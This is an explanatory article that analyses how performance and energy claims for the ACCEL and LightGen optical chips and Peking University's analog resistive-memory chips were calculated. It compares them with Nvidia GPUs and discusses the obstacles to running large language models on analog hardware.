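Chen and colleagues measured the parts of one output cycle separately and added them up, rather than timing an image from start to finish. The cycle starts with a reset that brings the two long wires back to the same voltage. The chip's output buffer was too slow to show this clearly, so the team charged the photodiodes by a route that takes 32 times as long, recorded 398.8 nanoseconds and divided by 32 to get 12.5 nanoseconds. The response, measured from the control signal until the output voltage starts to change, averaged 7.8 nanoseconds. The signal then has to build up until it can be clearly distinguished from the noise, which took 9.2 nanoseconds with 80 microwatts of incoming light and 2.1 nanoseconds with 350 microwatts.

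In the brighter light, the times for the individual parts add up to 22.4 nanoseconds. The chip's clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds, and the team allowed 12 ticks, or 24 nanoseconds, for each output. Three categories need three outputs, so the total is 72 nanoseconds. This looks like a fair description of the circuit, but it excludes the time the spatial light modulator (SLM) takes to write the picture and the final comparison of the three voltages.

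### Where the 4.38 nanojoules go

ACCEL used 4.38 nanojoules per image in the same test. Laser light accounted for about 3.4 nanojoules, the control unit for 0.6 and the memory for 0.4. The photocurrents that do the analog arithmetic used only 0.012. Over 72 nanoseconds, the total is an average power of 61 milliwatts.

The published energy figure includes all the light the laser emits, even light that never reaches the chip, but apparently not the electricity used to produce that light. Green lasers of this kind turn perhaps a tenth of their electricity into light. At that rate, the laser would need 34 nanojoules and the whole system 35, eight times the published figure.

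### Counting operations in a beam of light

To get from these measurements to TOPS, Chen and colleagues credit ACCEL with at least 3.28 × 10⁸ operations per image. The number has a simple origin. Each of ACCEL's glass plates has 160,000 squares, and 1,024 photodiodes receive the light. If light travels from every square of one plate to every photodiode, and each path counts as one multiplication and one addition, the optics perform

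2 × 160,000 × 1,024 = 327,680,000 operations.

The circuit adds 2 × 1,024 × 3 = 6,144. The headline figures follow by division:

- speed = 3.277 × 10⁸ operations ÷ 72 nanoseconds = 4.55 × 10¹⁵ per second, or 4,550 TOPS
- efficiency = 3.277 × 10⁸ operations ÷ 4.38 nanojoules = 7.48 × 10¹⁶ per joule, or 74,800 TOPS/W

The same formula gives the published count for the handwritten-digit version, 1.43 × 10⁸ operations, from a mask of 264 × 264 squares and a circuit with ten outputs. This version has only one plate, so the factor of two must stand for a multiplication and an addition. The second plate of the three-category version adds nothing to the count.

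The published count therefore treats the path of the light as a dense matrix in which every entry counts as a multiplication. This makes the ratings depend at least as much on the size of the mask as on what the chip achieves. On the ten-category digit task, ACCEL's speed was 595 TOPS and its efficiency 9,490 TOPS/W, both about an eighth of the headline figures, because the mask was smaller and ten outputs take longer than three. Etching squares half as wide into a plate of the same size would quadruple both ratings, even if accuracy did not change.

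Other ways of counting are possible, and all the rows below use the same 72 nanoseconds and 4.38 nanojoules.

| What counts as an operation | Operations per image | Speed (TOPS) | Efficiency (TOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every path from plate to plate and from plate to photodiodes | 51.5 billion | 716,000 | 11.8 million |
| Every path from one plate to the photodiodes, plus the circuit (published count) | 328 million | 4,550 | 74,800 |
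| Every entry of the matrix from image pixels to photodiodes | 134 million | 1,860 | 30,600 |
| The work a LeNet network needs for the same accuracy | 21.7 million | 301 | 4,950 |
| The electronic circuit alone | 6,144 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

Chen and colleagues' count of 328 million operations is a reasonable measure of the computation needed to simulate ACCEL's optics digitally. They could have claimed far more. They call their count a minimum, and it treats multiplying two complex numbers as one operation, although a digital chip needs several. A simulation would not need all 51.5 billion operations, because light spreads in the same way from every square, which lets a program use a standard shortcut, the fast Fourier transform. With the shortcut, simulating the two gaps behind ACCEL's plates would take roughly 250 million operations, not far from the published count.

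No one would classify images on a digital computer by simulating diffraction, so a more useful comparison is with the digital program that needs the fewest operations to give equally good answers. Chen and colleagues provide a version of this comparison. Their "LeNet-equivalent" count is the number of operations a LeNet network needs to match ACCEL's 82.0% accuracy on the three ImageNet categories. It comes to 2.17 × 10⁷, a fifteenth of the optical count. A more efficient modern network would probably reach 82% with fewer operations, which would lower ACCEL's equivalent speed accordingly.

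A proof by Kulce and colleagues, who had no part in ACCEL, helps explain why an optical operation is worth so little. It shows that ACCEL's two plates can control at most 319,999 independent quantities. The published count includes 164 million multiplications, or about 512 for each quantity. Convolutional networks also reuse each weight at many positions in an image, and everyone counts those operations in full, so reuse is not a fault in itself. But the designer of a convolutional network chooses a pattern of reuse that suits images, while diffraction determines the pattern in ACCEL.

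### One image at a time on the A100

Chen and colleagues also compared ACCEL with an A100 GPU without counting operations. They ran digital networks on the GPU and compared time and energy at the same accuracy on the three ImageNet categories. The GPU took 0.26 milliseconds and used 18.5 millijoules per image, so ACCEL was about 3,600 times faster and used about 4.2 million times less energy.

The A100 was nearly idle during this test. If its network needed about 21.7 million operations, as the LeNet-equivalent count suggests, the A100 performed 0.083 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Nvidia rates it at 156 TOPS for 32-bit numbers, the rating Chen and colleagues cite, so the test used about 0.05% of its capacity. Its average power was 71 watts (18.5 millijoules ÷ 0.26 milliseconds). That is not far above what an A100 draws when idle, and well below its limit of 300 or 400 watts, depending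 on the version.

At its full rating, the A100 would finish one such image every 139 nanoseconds. It actually ran about 1,900 times slower than that, and ACCEL's LeNet-equivalent speed is 1.9 times the A100's rating. Multiplying these two ratios gives the factor of 3,600.

The energy advantage holds up much better. Chen and colleagues put GPUs at about 0.52 TOPS/W, or 156 TOPS divided by 300 watts. The A100's efficiency in the test was about 440 times lower than that. If it had reached 0.52 TOPS/W, ACCEL would still have been 9,500 times more efficient. Even if the laser's electricity makes ACCEL eight times less efficient, the advantage is still more than a thousandfold.

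A GPU processes single small images inefficiently because starting each layer of a network takes several microseconds, however little the layer has to compute. Batching spreads this startup time over many images. In an invented but plausible example, if the fixed time is 0.25 milliseconds and each image adds one microsecond, a batch of 1,000 takes 1.25 milliseconds, or 1.25 microseconds per image, and ACCEL would be 17 times faster per image. Chen and colleagues plotted batched runs on the A100 as dashed lines in their graphs, but took their headline ratios from the runs with one image at a time.

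They defend this choice with the example of a self-driving car, which cannot collect future images to fill a batch. But a car may not need the answer so soon. At 30 metres per second, it moves 8 millimetres in the 0.26 milliseconds the A100 takes. A camera that takes 60 pictures per second leaves almost 17 milliseconds between them, so the A100 would be idle 98% of the time. A latency advantage of this size matters for much faster processes, such as sorting particles in a stream or controlling a laser.

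A data-center GPU is also the wrong digital comparison for such jobs. Particle physicists run small neural networks in less than a microsecond on programmable chips called FPGAs, because their detectors require results that quickly. Those networks are much smaller than the one in ACCEL's test, but they show that a delay of 0.26 milliseconds comes from the GPU and its software rather than from digital arithmetic. A chip for small devices would be a fairer comparison on energy. Google's 2019 Edge TPU is rated at 2 TOPS/W, so 21.7 million operations would take it 11 microjoules, still about 2,500 times ACCEL's 4.38 nanojoules.

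### How one chip was both 3.7 and 3,000 times faster

Press reports of ACCEL's advantage differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, though the two best-known figures both come from real data. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023) divides ACCEL's 4,600 TOPS by 1,248 TOPS, one of the A100's peak ratings. That rating applies to 8-bit numbers and to networks in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern. As with some optical chips, the count is generous, because Nvidia includes the multiplications by zero that the GPU skips.

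*Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster*, a news article reposted by Tsinghua University, evidently uses the measured times per image instead. The ratio of 0.26 milliseconds to 72 nanoseconds is 3,600, which could have been rounded down to "3,000 times", and the energy ratio of 4.2 million fits the article's "4 million times". But the article attaches the 3,000 to ACCEL's speed of 4.6 peta-operations per second, which would put the A100 at only 1.5 TOPS, about 1% of the rating that Chen and colleagues used.

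| ACCEL's advantage in speed | Figure for ACCEL | Figure for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 301 TOPS, LeNet-equivalent | 156 TOPS, rating for 32-bit numbers |
| 3.7 times | 4,600 TOPS, published count | 1,248 TOPS, rating for 8-bit numbers with half the weights zero |
| 29 times | 4,550 TOPS, published count | 156 TOPS, rating for 32-bit numbers |
| 3,600 times | 72 nanoseconds per image | 0.26 milliseconds per image, one at a time |

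According to the ACCEL paper's abstract, the chip's speed advantage is about one order of magnitude, which is consistent with the ratio of 29. ACCEL's LeNet-equivalent speed would be only half the A100's 8-bit rating of 624 TOPS, which excludes the extra speed gained by skipping zeros. All of these ratios are calculated correctly, but only the ratio of 3,600 compares two systems doing the same job.

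Tom's Hardware seems to have printed both well-known figures. Its article carries a correction notice dated 5 November 2023. In a comment below the article, a reader quotes an earlier version that gave an advantage of 3,000 times, which the reader could not reconcile with the operation counts beside it. The corrected article still wrongly converts 72 nanoseconds per image to about 13,000 images per second, when the correct figure is nearly 14 million.

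Tsinghua claimed that the energy needed to run existing chips for an hour could power ACCEL for over 500 years. This roughly matches the ratio of energy used per image, since 4.2 million hours is about 480 years, but it assumes that ACCEL would classify images only as fast as the A100 and use no energy between them. Running continuously at full speed, ACCEL would draw 61 milliwatts and use up the A100's hourly 71 watt-hours in 49 days, though it would classify far more images in that time.

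### The light that a camera gets for free

All the published figures for ACCEL leave out the SLM that wrote the test images onto the laser beam. Liquid-crystal SLMs commonly show about 60 images per second. At that rate, the whole laboratory set-up could classify 60 images per second, while the A100 classified about 3,800 even when processing them one at a time. At 60 images per second, an SLM that draws 3 watts would use 50 millijoules per image, nearly three times as much as the A100 used.

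Chen and colleagues have a good answer to this, at least for cameras, because light from a real scene already carries the picture and a finished product would need no SLM. Daylight or a lamp could also replace the laser, the largest item in the energy budget, which would reduce consumption to about 1 nanojoule per image. A GPU needs a camera to expose, digitize and transmit each picture before it can start, and the comparison with the A100 includes no separate time or energy figures for those steps.

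Weaker light would slow ACCEL down, however. In the measurements above, the build-up time is inversely proportional to the light's power (80 × 9.2 and 350 × 2.1 both come to about 735). At 1 microwatt, the signal would take about 735 nanoseconds to build up, and an image with three categories would take 2.3 microseconds. This would still be more than 100 times faster than the A100 with single images, provided that noise does not get worse during the longer exposure. The phone-flashlight experiment tested ACCEL's accuracy in weaker light, but the figures of 72 nanoseconds and 4.38 nanojoules apply to laser light.

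The argument that the input light takes no energy to supply fails for images already stored as files, which is the usual case in a data center. A device has to convert those files back into light, and a complete calculation of speed and energy has to include that step.

### LightGen's 54 watts

For LightGen, Lightelligence gives a speed of 3.57 × 10⁴ TOPS, an efficiency of 664 TOPS/W and a computing density of 262 TOPS per square millimetre. Two divisions show what these figures cover:

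- power = 35,700 TOPS ÷ 664 TOPS/W = 54 watts
- area = 35,700 TOPS ÷ 262 TOPS per square millimetre = 136 square millimetres

The density figure is based on the area of the optical chip alone. The efficiency figure probably also covers a laser, a spatial light modulator and a scientific camera, because etched glass and fibers draw no power and these devices could easily use 54 watts between them. If the area included the whole set-up, and that took up a sheet of A4 paper, a modest allowance, the density would be about 0.6 TOPS per square millimetre instead of 262.

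ACCEL's published efficiency is more than 100 times LightGen's, although LightGen is the newer chip. Much of this gap comes from differences in which parts of the system are counted. ACCEL's 61 milliwatts exclude the spatial light modulator (SLM) and the electricity used to generate the laser light.

In the LightGen abstract, Chen and colleagues describe the speed and efficiency as "measured end-to-end". Lightelligence and Zhang, in a newspaper article, both call the same figures conservative estimates. Both descriptions can be true if the team measured time and energy but estimated the number of operations, as it had to for ACCEL. Zhang also quotes a statement from the paper that the gains "corresponded well" with the measured savings in time and energy. This gives LightGen's figures stronger support than those for ACCEL, whose speed advantage over the A100 ranged from 1.9 to 3,600 times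 depending on the method.

The claim of "more than two orders of magnitude" over the A100 also implies that the team used a GPU rating below 357 TOPS, a hundredth of LightGen's speed. The A100's ratings of 156 TOPS for 32-bit numbers and 312 TOPS for 16-bit numbers are low enough, and give advantages of 229 and 114 times. The 8-bit rating of 624 TOPS would give only 57 times, and the 1,248 TOPS that Tom's Hardware used for ACCEL would give 29 times.

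The measured savings can also be roughly checked. An A100 takes about two seconds to generate a 512 × 512 pixel image with Stable Diffusion in 50 steps. If LightGen was 100 times faster, it took about 20 milliseconds, close to the time an ordinary SLM takes to change its image. At 54 watts, LightGen would use about 1 joule per image, compared with about 600 joules for a GPU running at 300 watts.

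If this reading is right, LightGen's speed advantage depends largely on which digital model it is compared with. Faster versions of Stable Diffusion that need only four steps would cut the GPU's time to less than a fifth of a second, making LightGen about eight times faster. StyleGAN needs a single pass and makes a picture in a few hundredths of a second or less on a modern GPU, so LightGen might be no faster, though it could still use several times less energy.

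### A theoretical figure 160,000 times higher

Lightelligence projects that LightGen could reach 5.69 × 10⁹ TOPS with a faster SLM, about 160,000 times the experimental speed. The optics would perform the same operations for each picture, and only the wait between pictures would shrink. The ratio therefore implies that the optics need about one second of every 160,000 that LightGen runs, and the rest is spent waiting for the SLM.

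If a picture takes 20 milliseconds now, the projected chip would make one every 125 nanoseconds, or 8 million per second. At 512 × 512 pixels per picture, the camera would have to record about 2 trillion pixels per second. Each exposure would also collect 160,000 times less light unless the laser became that much stronger. A faster spatial light modulator (SLM) alone would therefore not produce the projected speed, and Lightelligence's figure is best read as a limit set by the glass.

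### Peking University's simulated factorizer

According to Сизов, the Peking University chip runs 12 times faster than its digital predecessors, uses more than 200 times less energy, and proved efficient on datasets comparable in size to the Netflix and Yahoo databases. In the group's *Nature Communications* paper, such gains come from a simulated design with 1,108 cores, each with an array of 256 × 66 cells. Each array is wide enough for two copies of a table with 32 features, plus the compensation cells. The design has 18.7 million cells, nearly a million times the 20 used in the experiment.

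The group also calculated the digital chip's figures, scaling the performance of Nvidia's H100 from peak ratings instead of running the factorization on one. A GPU factorizing a table with many missing entries spends most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory, so its real speed may not scale with its peak rating, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

The simulation includes the time needed to program the memory cells, which is 54% of the total, and the power used by the converters, which is 92% of the total. Simple accounts of analog computing leave both out. If the programming took twice as long as the group assumes, the total time would rise by 54% and the speed advantage would fall from 12 times to about 8. If it took ten times as long, the advantage would fall to 2. Faster circuits would help little, because even if everything except the programming took no time,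 the design would not quite double its speed.

The energy projection also depends on the converters. They use 92% of the power, so doubling their consumption would reduce the projected advantage from 200 times to about 104 times. The remaining 8% goes to everything else, including the arrays and amplifiers, where the new circuit saves the most compared with its predecessor.

### What happened to a "thousandfold" projection

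A sister project shows how such projections can change once a chip exists. For its equation solver of October 2025, Peking University projected 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of top digital processors. *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* (张, 2026) reports that Anatrix's AX100, the chip later built on this work, solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts. This comes to at most 8 nanojoules per solution.

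The thousandfold speed gain claimed in the article's Chinese headline probably comes from comparing the 100 nanoseconds with the time a digital chip needs for a problem with 512 unknowns. 张 puts that time at between tens of microseconds and more than 100 microseconds, for about 500 million multiplications and additions. That workload fits a full inversion of the matrix with complex numbers. Solving a single equation with real numbers takes about a tenth as many operations.

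The reported gains over actual digital hardware are smaller. On a wireless communications task with 128 × 128 matrices, the AX100's equivalent throughput was 20 to 207 times that of specialized digital chips and GPUs, and its equivalent energy efficiency was 27.6 to 61.3 times theirs. Global Times attributes this comparison to the company's own evaluation.

Gains for whole applications were smaller still. 张 reports that complete motion-control and planning programs for robots ran 150% to 500% faster, or 2.5 to 6 times as fast. The chip speeds up only the equation-solving, and a robot's program does many other things. 张 also mentions savings of 92% and 56% in the work of training two small AI models, each with fewer than three million parameters, but attributes them to a different training method that needs more equation-solving. These savings therefore don't compare the AX100 with a GPU.

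### What each figure includes

The three sets of figures have little in common when compared part by part. The entries marked "probably" follow from LightGen's 54 watts.

| | ACCEL | LightGen | Peking University's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the figures | Time and energy from measured parts, operations calculated | Time and energy measured, operations estimated | Simulation |
| Laser | Light output only | Probably included | Not needed |
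| SLM | Left out | Included in the time, probably in the power | Not needed |
| Photodiodes or camera | Included | Probably included | Not needed |
| Converters | None in the three-category test | Inside the SLM and the camera | Included, 92% of the power |
| Loading the weights | Done before the test | Permanently etched | Included, 54% of the time |
| Host computer | Left out | Unclear | Unclear |

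ACCEL's energy figure covers the core components of a future camera, while LightGen's covers something closer to a complete laboratory setup. Peking University's figure is for a large chip that exists only in simulation. Ranking the three by TOPS/W would mostly reflect differences in what each figure counts as part of the system.

### Against newer GPUs

The A100 came out in 2020, and the rated speeds of Nvidia's chips have risen steeply since. Its B200, announced in 2024, is rated at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, not counting any speedup from skipping zeros. This is about the same as ACCEL's published speed and 15 times ACCEL's LeNet-equivalent speed. Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU, presented in January 2026, at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, compared with 35,700 trillion operations per second for LightGen. The optical chips' raw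 speed is therefore no longer exceptional, although Nvidia's figures are peak ratings for low-precision numbers and real programs usually reach only part of them.

The B200's rating works out to an energy efficiency of 4.5 TOPS/W. LightGen's figure is about 150 times that, and ACCEL's LeNet-equivalent figure is about 1,100 times that. A newer GPU would also do little to shorten the 0.26 milliseconds that the A100 took to process a single small image. Most of that time probably went into starting the layers of the network, and a chip with more arithmetic units starts them hardly any faster.

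## What limits these methods in larger AI systems

ACCEL, LightGen and the Peking University chip each do one small task, while most AI computing now goes into much larger models. The largest are language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, a kind of network introduced in 2017 in which every new token draws on the tokens before it. Analog hardware looks well suited to transformers because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, but few researchers have worked out what running a real model on it would involve. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025), which proposes a processor made of light emitters and detectors, refers to only a handful of papers that analyse real large-scale language models.

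### Converting signals at every step

An array that multiplies an *N* × *N* matrix by a list of *N* numbers needs *N* conversions on the way in and *N* on the way out. In between, it performs *N*² multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2*N*² operations. The converter energy per operation is therefore

*N*(*E*ᵢₙ + *E*ₒᵤₜ) / 2*N*² = (*E*ᵢₙ + *E*ₒᵤₜ) / 2*N*,

where *E*ᵢₙ and *E*ₒᵤₜ are the energies of one input and one output conversion. The cost falls as 1/*N* because each converted input takes part in *N* multiplications. The table assumes that one conversion of each kind takes 10 picojoules in total, a round figure chosen for illustration.

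| *N* | Conversions | Operations | Converter energy per operation | Highest possible efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 1.25 picojoules | 0.8 TOPS/W |
| 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 0.078 picojoules | 12.8 TOPS/W |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 0.005 picojoules | 200 TOPS/W |

The last column assumes that only the converters use energy. Nvidia's B200 GPU uses about 0.22 picojoules for a complete 8-bit operation at its rated speed and power. With these converters, an analog array would need at least 23 inputs and outputs for the conversions alone to use less energy per operation than the B200.

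Many experimental optical chips are smaller. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) connected an optical crossbar to PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. It has nine inputs and three outputs, so it performs 54 operations for 12 conversions, or 4.5 per conversion. *LightIN*, a programmable optical chip that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices, uses 1.875 picojoules for each paired multiplication and addition, or 0.94 picojoules per operation, about four times the B200's figure.

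The best way to reduce converter energy per operation is to use a larger array. With the same converters, going from 64 inputs to 1,000 would cut it almost 16-fold, but each output would be harder to read accurately. If inputs and weights are 4-bit numbers from 0 to 15, one product can be as large as 225. A sum of 64 products can reach 14,400, and a sum of 1,000 can reach 225,000. An 8-bit converter that covers the full range distinguishes 256 levels, so its steps are 56 units wide in the smaller array and 879 in the larger one. Finer steps need a more precise converter, which uses more energy, so the real saving is smaller than if energy per operation fell as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of inputs.

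Large arrays also deviate from their idealized designs. *What Should a Sensor Output?* describes how a Chinese-led team spent nearly three years developing a 32 × 32 array of light-sensitive memory cells. In a small array, the currents on a shared wire added up as Kirchhoff's current law predicts, but in the full array, uneven cells, leakage, imperfect contacts and wire resistance distorted the sum.

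When a layer is too big for the array, the system has to process it in pieces. Layers of 4,096 × 4,096 weights are common in language models of moderate size. A 64 × 64 array would have to work through 4,096 blocks at 128 conversions each, or 524,288 in total, while a single array of the full size would need 8,192. Digital circuits would also have to add up 64 partial results for every output. *ENLighten* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch between small optical chips and large transformers as one of two main bottlenecks, along with the overhead of conversion and data movement.

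A system could avoid most conversions by passing analog signals straight from layer to layer, but there is still no practical way to perform the nonlinear step with light. Hybrid processors therefore return to electronics between layers, and the repeated conversions can cancel the gains from optical multiplication (Zhou and Dong, 2026, *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*).

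### The share of the work that stays digital

Suppose that 80% of a system's energy goes into work that an analog chip can do with a hundredth of the energy. Out of every 100 joules, the analog part falls from 80 to 0.8, and the other 20 stay the same. The total is 20.8 joules, so the whole system improves 4.8 times. In general, if a share *p* of the energy falls by a factor *g*, the total falls by a factor of

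1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*g*).

An analog chip's effect on a system's total energy use depends on how much of that energy goes to the operations it can take over. If multiplication uses 80% of the energy, even a multiplier that used none would improve the system's efficiency only fivefold. If the chip can take over operations that use 50% of the energy, making them a hundred times more efficient roughly halves the total. With the same gain, the total falls by a factor of about 17 if the share is 95%, and about 50 if it is 99%.

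In a transformer, the digital share includes nonlinear functions, control and the movement of data between chips. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* puts the energy used by communication between servers at a few tens of picojoules per bit, and that used by a digital multiplication and addition at about one picojoule. At 30 picojoules per bit, sending a single 16-bit number to another server takes as much energy as about 480 multiplications and additions. Lightmatter, an American company that has built one of the most capable optical processors, acknowledges in *A New Kind of Computer* that data transfer would limit overall efficiency even if the arithmetic used almost no energy.

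Moving more stages into the analog hardware can shrink the digital share. Nanjing University and the National University of Singapore did this with LightTok, the 32 × 32 sensor that had wiring problems. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers describing the patch. An ordinary camera first has to digitize the image, store it and send it to a processor. In LightTok, each pixel senses light, stores the result and takes part in the computation. The control circuits select a block of pixels and apply a sequence of voltages, and the output current is the token.

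In tests, a system with this sensor recognized images with 87.3% accuracy, close to that of ordinary software, according to Xinhua's *Chinese-led team develops energy-efficient vision chip* (2026). Energy efficiency improved more than tenfold, but only in the tokenization stage. If that stage took 30% of a device's energy, a tenfold gain would cut the device's total energy use by 27%.

How much the sensor saves depends heavily on the device. In ViT-Base, a widely used vision transformer, turning patches into tokens accounts for about 0.7% of the arithmetic, and later layers do the rest. But the sensor also avoids reading out and storing a full image, which can matter a great deal in a small camera that runs a small model. It would save nothing in a data center, where images arrive as files.

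### Getting a precise answer from imprecise cells

Higher analog precision takes more energy because the signal has to be stronger relative to the noise. Photon noise grows with the square root of the amount of light, so halving the relative error, which adds one bit of precision, takes four times as much light. Adding four bits takes 256 times as much. Lightmatter also reports that the energy use of photonic computing rises exponentially with precision, and even faster in some cases.

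The strongest answer so far is the Peking University group's equation solver of October 2025. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, combine a fast, approximate circuit with a slower one that checks its results. They solve *A***x** = **b**, which means finding the list of numbers **x** that the matrix *A* turns into **b**. The fast circuit produces an estimate of **x**, and the slower one multiplies it by *A* to find how far the result is from **b**. The fast circuit then solves for a correction, and the cycle repeats.

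The method also works with a single unknown. For example, the answer to the equation 3.3 × *x* = 9.9 is 3. If the rough circuit can store only whole numbers, it uses 3 in place of 3.3 and divides by the wrong number every time.

| Cycle | Correction from the rough circuit | Answer so far | Remaining gap, 9.9 − 3.3 × answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 ÷ 3 = 3.3 | 3.3 | −0.99 |
| 2 | −0.99 ÷ 3 = −0.33 | 2.97 | 0.099 |
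| 3 | 0.099 ÷ 3 = 0.033 | 3.003 | −0.0099 |

Because the stored number is about 10% off, the error shrinks tenfold in each cycle, from 0.3 to 0.03 to 0.003, which adds about 3.3 bits of precision each time. Random errors in the rough circuit also do little harm. If noise turned the first answer into 3.5, the gap would be −1.65, the next correction −0.55 and the new answer 2.95.

But the checking step has to be accurate. If the checking circuit used 3.4 instead of 3.3, the answers would settle at 2.91. Zuo and colleagues get accurate multiplication from coarse memory cells through bit slicing, which spreads each number over several cells. Their cells have eight levels, so each holds one digit from 0 to 7. The number 1,234 equals 2 × 512 + 3 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 2, so four cells can store it as 2, 3, 2 and 2. Each array multiplies one set of digits, and digital circuits scale the results and add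 them up. A cell's conductance can be slightly off without changing the answer, as long as the circuit still reads the right digit.

### What the solver did in the laboratory

Zuo and colleagues first solved a 4 × 4 problem with 12-bit numbers. The rough circuit's answers were off by 19% on average, or about 2.4 bits of precision. After three cycles, the remaining errors were around 0.001. The three checks took 288 low-precision array multiplications, and all 1,152 numbers they produced were exactly right. A digital chip could do the same checks with 48 ordinary 12-bit multiplications, so an analog method has little advantage at this size.

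With a different 4 × 4 matrix, the solver reached 24-bit precision after nine cycles, gaining about three bits per cycle. This is comparable to the precision of the 32-bit floating-point numbers used in ordinary scientific computing. In the largest test, the solver inverted a 16 × 16 matrix, which took 16 separate solutions. After ten cycles each, the relative errors were around one ten-millionth.

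The arrays in the rough circuit for that test were only 4 × 4. The team handled larger matrices with BlockAMC, a method that divides a matrix into blocks and recovers the full answer through a sequence of smaller solutions and multiplications. The number of steps grows with the size of the matrix. By the team's formulas, a matrix four times as wide as the array needs nine solving steps and 30 multiplications per cycle.

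The solver was also a laboratory assembly rather than a single chip. The rough circuit was a board with an 8 × 8 array and separate amplifiers and converters. A memory chip with about a million cells did the multiplications, and a personal computer controlled both.

The method works poorly for some matrices. The corrections shrink only if the coarse copy of the matrix is close enough to the real one. In the one-unknown example, storing 1.5 would make each error 1.2 times as large as the one before. Convergence also slows when the cells are inaccurate or the matrix is ill-conditioned.

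### What the solver's "1,000 times" compares

Zuo and colleagues measured about 120 nanoseconds for one rough solution of a 4 × 4 problem and about 60 nanoseconds for one array multiplication. They then used a model to project the performance of larger systems, assuming arrays of 32 × 32 cells, 16 times as many as in their 8 × 8 array. For 128 × 128 matrices divided into blocks, the projected speed is about 10 times that of digital processors, and the projected energy efficiency is three to five times theirs.

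Reaching 1,000 times depends on further assumptions. An array that could hold the whole 128 × 128 matrix would improve both speed and energy efficiency by about another factor of ten, and amplifiers faster than those in the experiment would add a factor of four. But Zuo and colleagues also explain that large solving circuits are hard to build because all the rows and columns have to be active together, which produces large currents, and because the feedback amplifies noise. They consider arrays of 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 a more realistic goal.

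The comparison uses one core of an Nvidia H100 GPU as its digital baseline. The complete H100 has nearly 17,000 such cores, so 1,000 times the speed of one core is about 6% of the whole GPU's peak. Zuo and colleagues scale the GPU's figures down to one core because its throughput grows in proportion to the number of cores. This compares small circuits and gives little evidence about replacing a whole GPU. The projected hundredfold gain in energy efficiency is more meaningful than the speed figure because the choice of one core does not affect it, though it relies on the same larger arrays and faster amplifiers.

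News coverage left out much of this. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip*, for example, reported that the device beat top GPUs by as much as 1,000 times after "adjustments".

### The precision that neural networks need

The solver's refinement works because checking an answer takes only multiplication, which is easier than finding one. Running a neural network already consists mostly of multiplication, so there is no easier check to use. A language model could use bit slicing, which would need several arrays and several passes for each layer, but it could not use the refinement cycle in the same way. The solver may be more useful for wireless networks, where the task is to solve equations. In a test with 128 antennas and eight users, it matched a 32-bit digital processor after three cycles.

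Neural networks tolerate low precision, and current hardware runs many of them with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. A wide range of values is harder to handle. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that in language models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few of the numbers passing between layers are often around 100 times larger than the typical ones. If a converter's 256 levels have to cover −100 to 100, each step is about 0.8 wide, so typical values near 1 lose most of their detail.

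Lightmatter's processor uses a number format called adaptive block floating point to limit the precision lost to extreme values. It divides long lists of numbers into blocks and scales each block by its largest value before converting it, so an extreme value reduces precision only in its own block. Digital circuits undo the scaling after the multiplication.

The processor also amplifies the analog result before digitizing it. Suppose the converter's steps are 1 unit wide and the signal is 0.4, which it would round to zero. Amplified eight times, the signal is 3.2, the converter outputs 3, and dividing by eight gives 0.375. Amplification also pushes very large signals beyond the converter's range, so the designers have to choose a level that clips few of them.

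### Storing billions of weights

LightGen's two million etched delays keep their values without power, but those values can't be changed. Even if each delay could represent one weight, a language model with 8 billion weights would need 4,000 chips of LightGen's size, with a total area of about half a square metre. Every new version of the model would require 4,000 newly etched chips.

Programmable optical weights take up a lot of room. Each optical core in Lightmatter's processor measures 14 × 24.96 millimetres and holds a 128 × 128 matrix (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). At that density, 8 billion weights would cover about 170 square metres, so an optical processor of this kind has to load weights from ordinary memory one set at a time. Lightmatter's four cores together hold 65,536 weights, so an 8-billion-weight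 model would have to load about 122,000 sets for every token.

The processor's rated speed would allow about 4,000 tokens per second for such a model. Generating tokens at that rate for a single user, with one byte per weight, would require the memory to deliver about 33 trillion bytes per second, roughly four times what the B200's memory can supply. Memory would limit the speed, so faster optics would not increase it.

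Loading weights also uses energy. Patel and Singh put one access to an external memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for 64 bits, or about 160 to 325 picojoules per byte. Those values describe older chip technology, but the proportions are still useful. If each one-byte weight is used for only one multiplication and addition, which takes about one picojoule digitally, eliminating the energy used by that arithmetic would save less than 1% of the total.

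Batching helps here, as it does with GPUs, because many users can share each set of weights. But each conversation needs its own key-value cache, where a transformer stores two kinds of lists for every token: keys, which are used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and values, which supply its content. The processor has to read this cache again for every new token. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B adds 65,536 numbers to the cache for each token. Patel and Singh calculate that its cache takes 0.5 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000, more than the 16 gigabytes for the weights.

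Resistive memory suits the weights much better than the cache. The technology behind the Peking University solver has reached a density of 15.43 million bits per square millimetre. With three eight-level cells per weight, 8 billion weights would take about 1,500 square millimetres, roughly the area of two large GPU chips. The arrays would also need converters, which dominate the area of the solver that Zuo and colleagues designed. Even so, a complete language model could plausibly be stored in resistive memory, but not in optical components.

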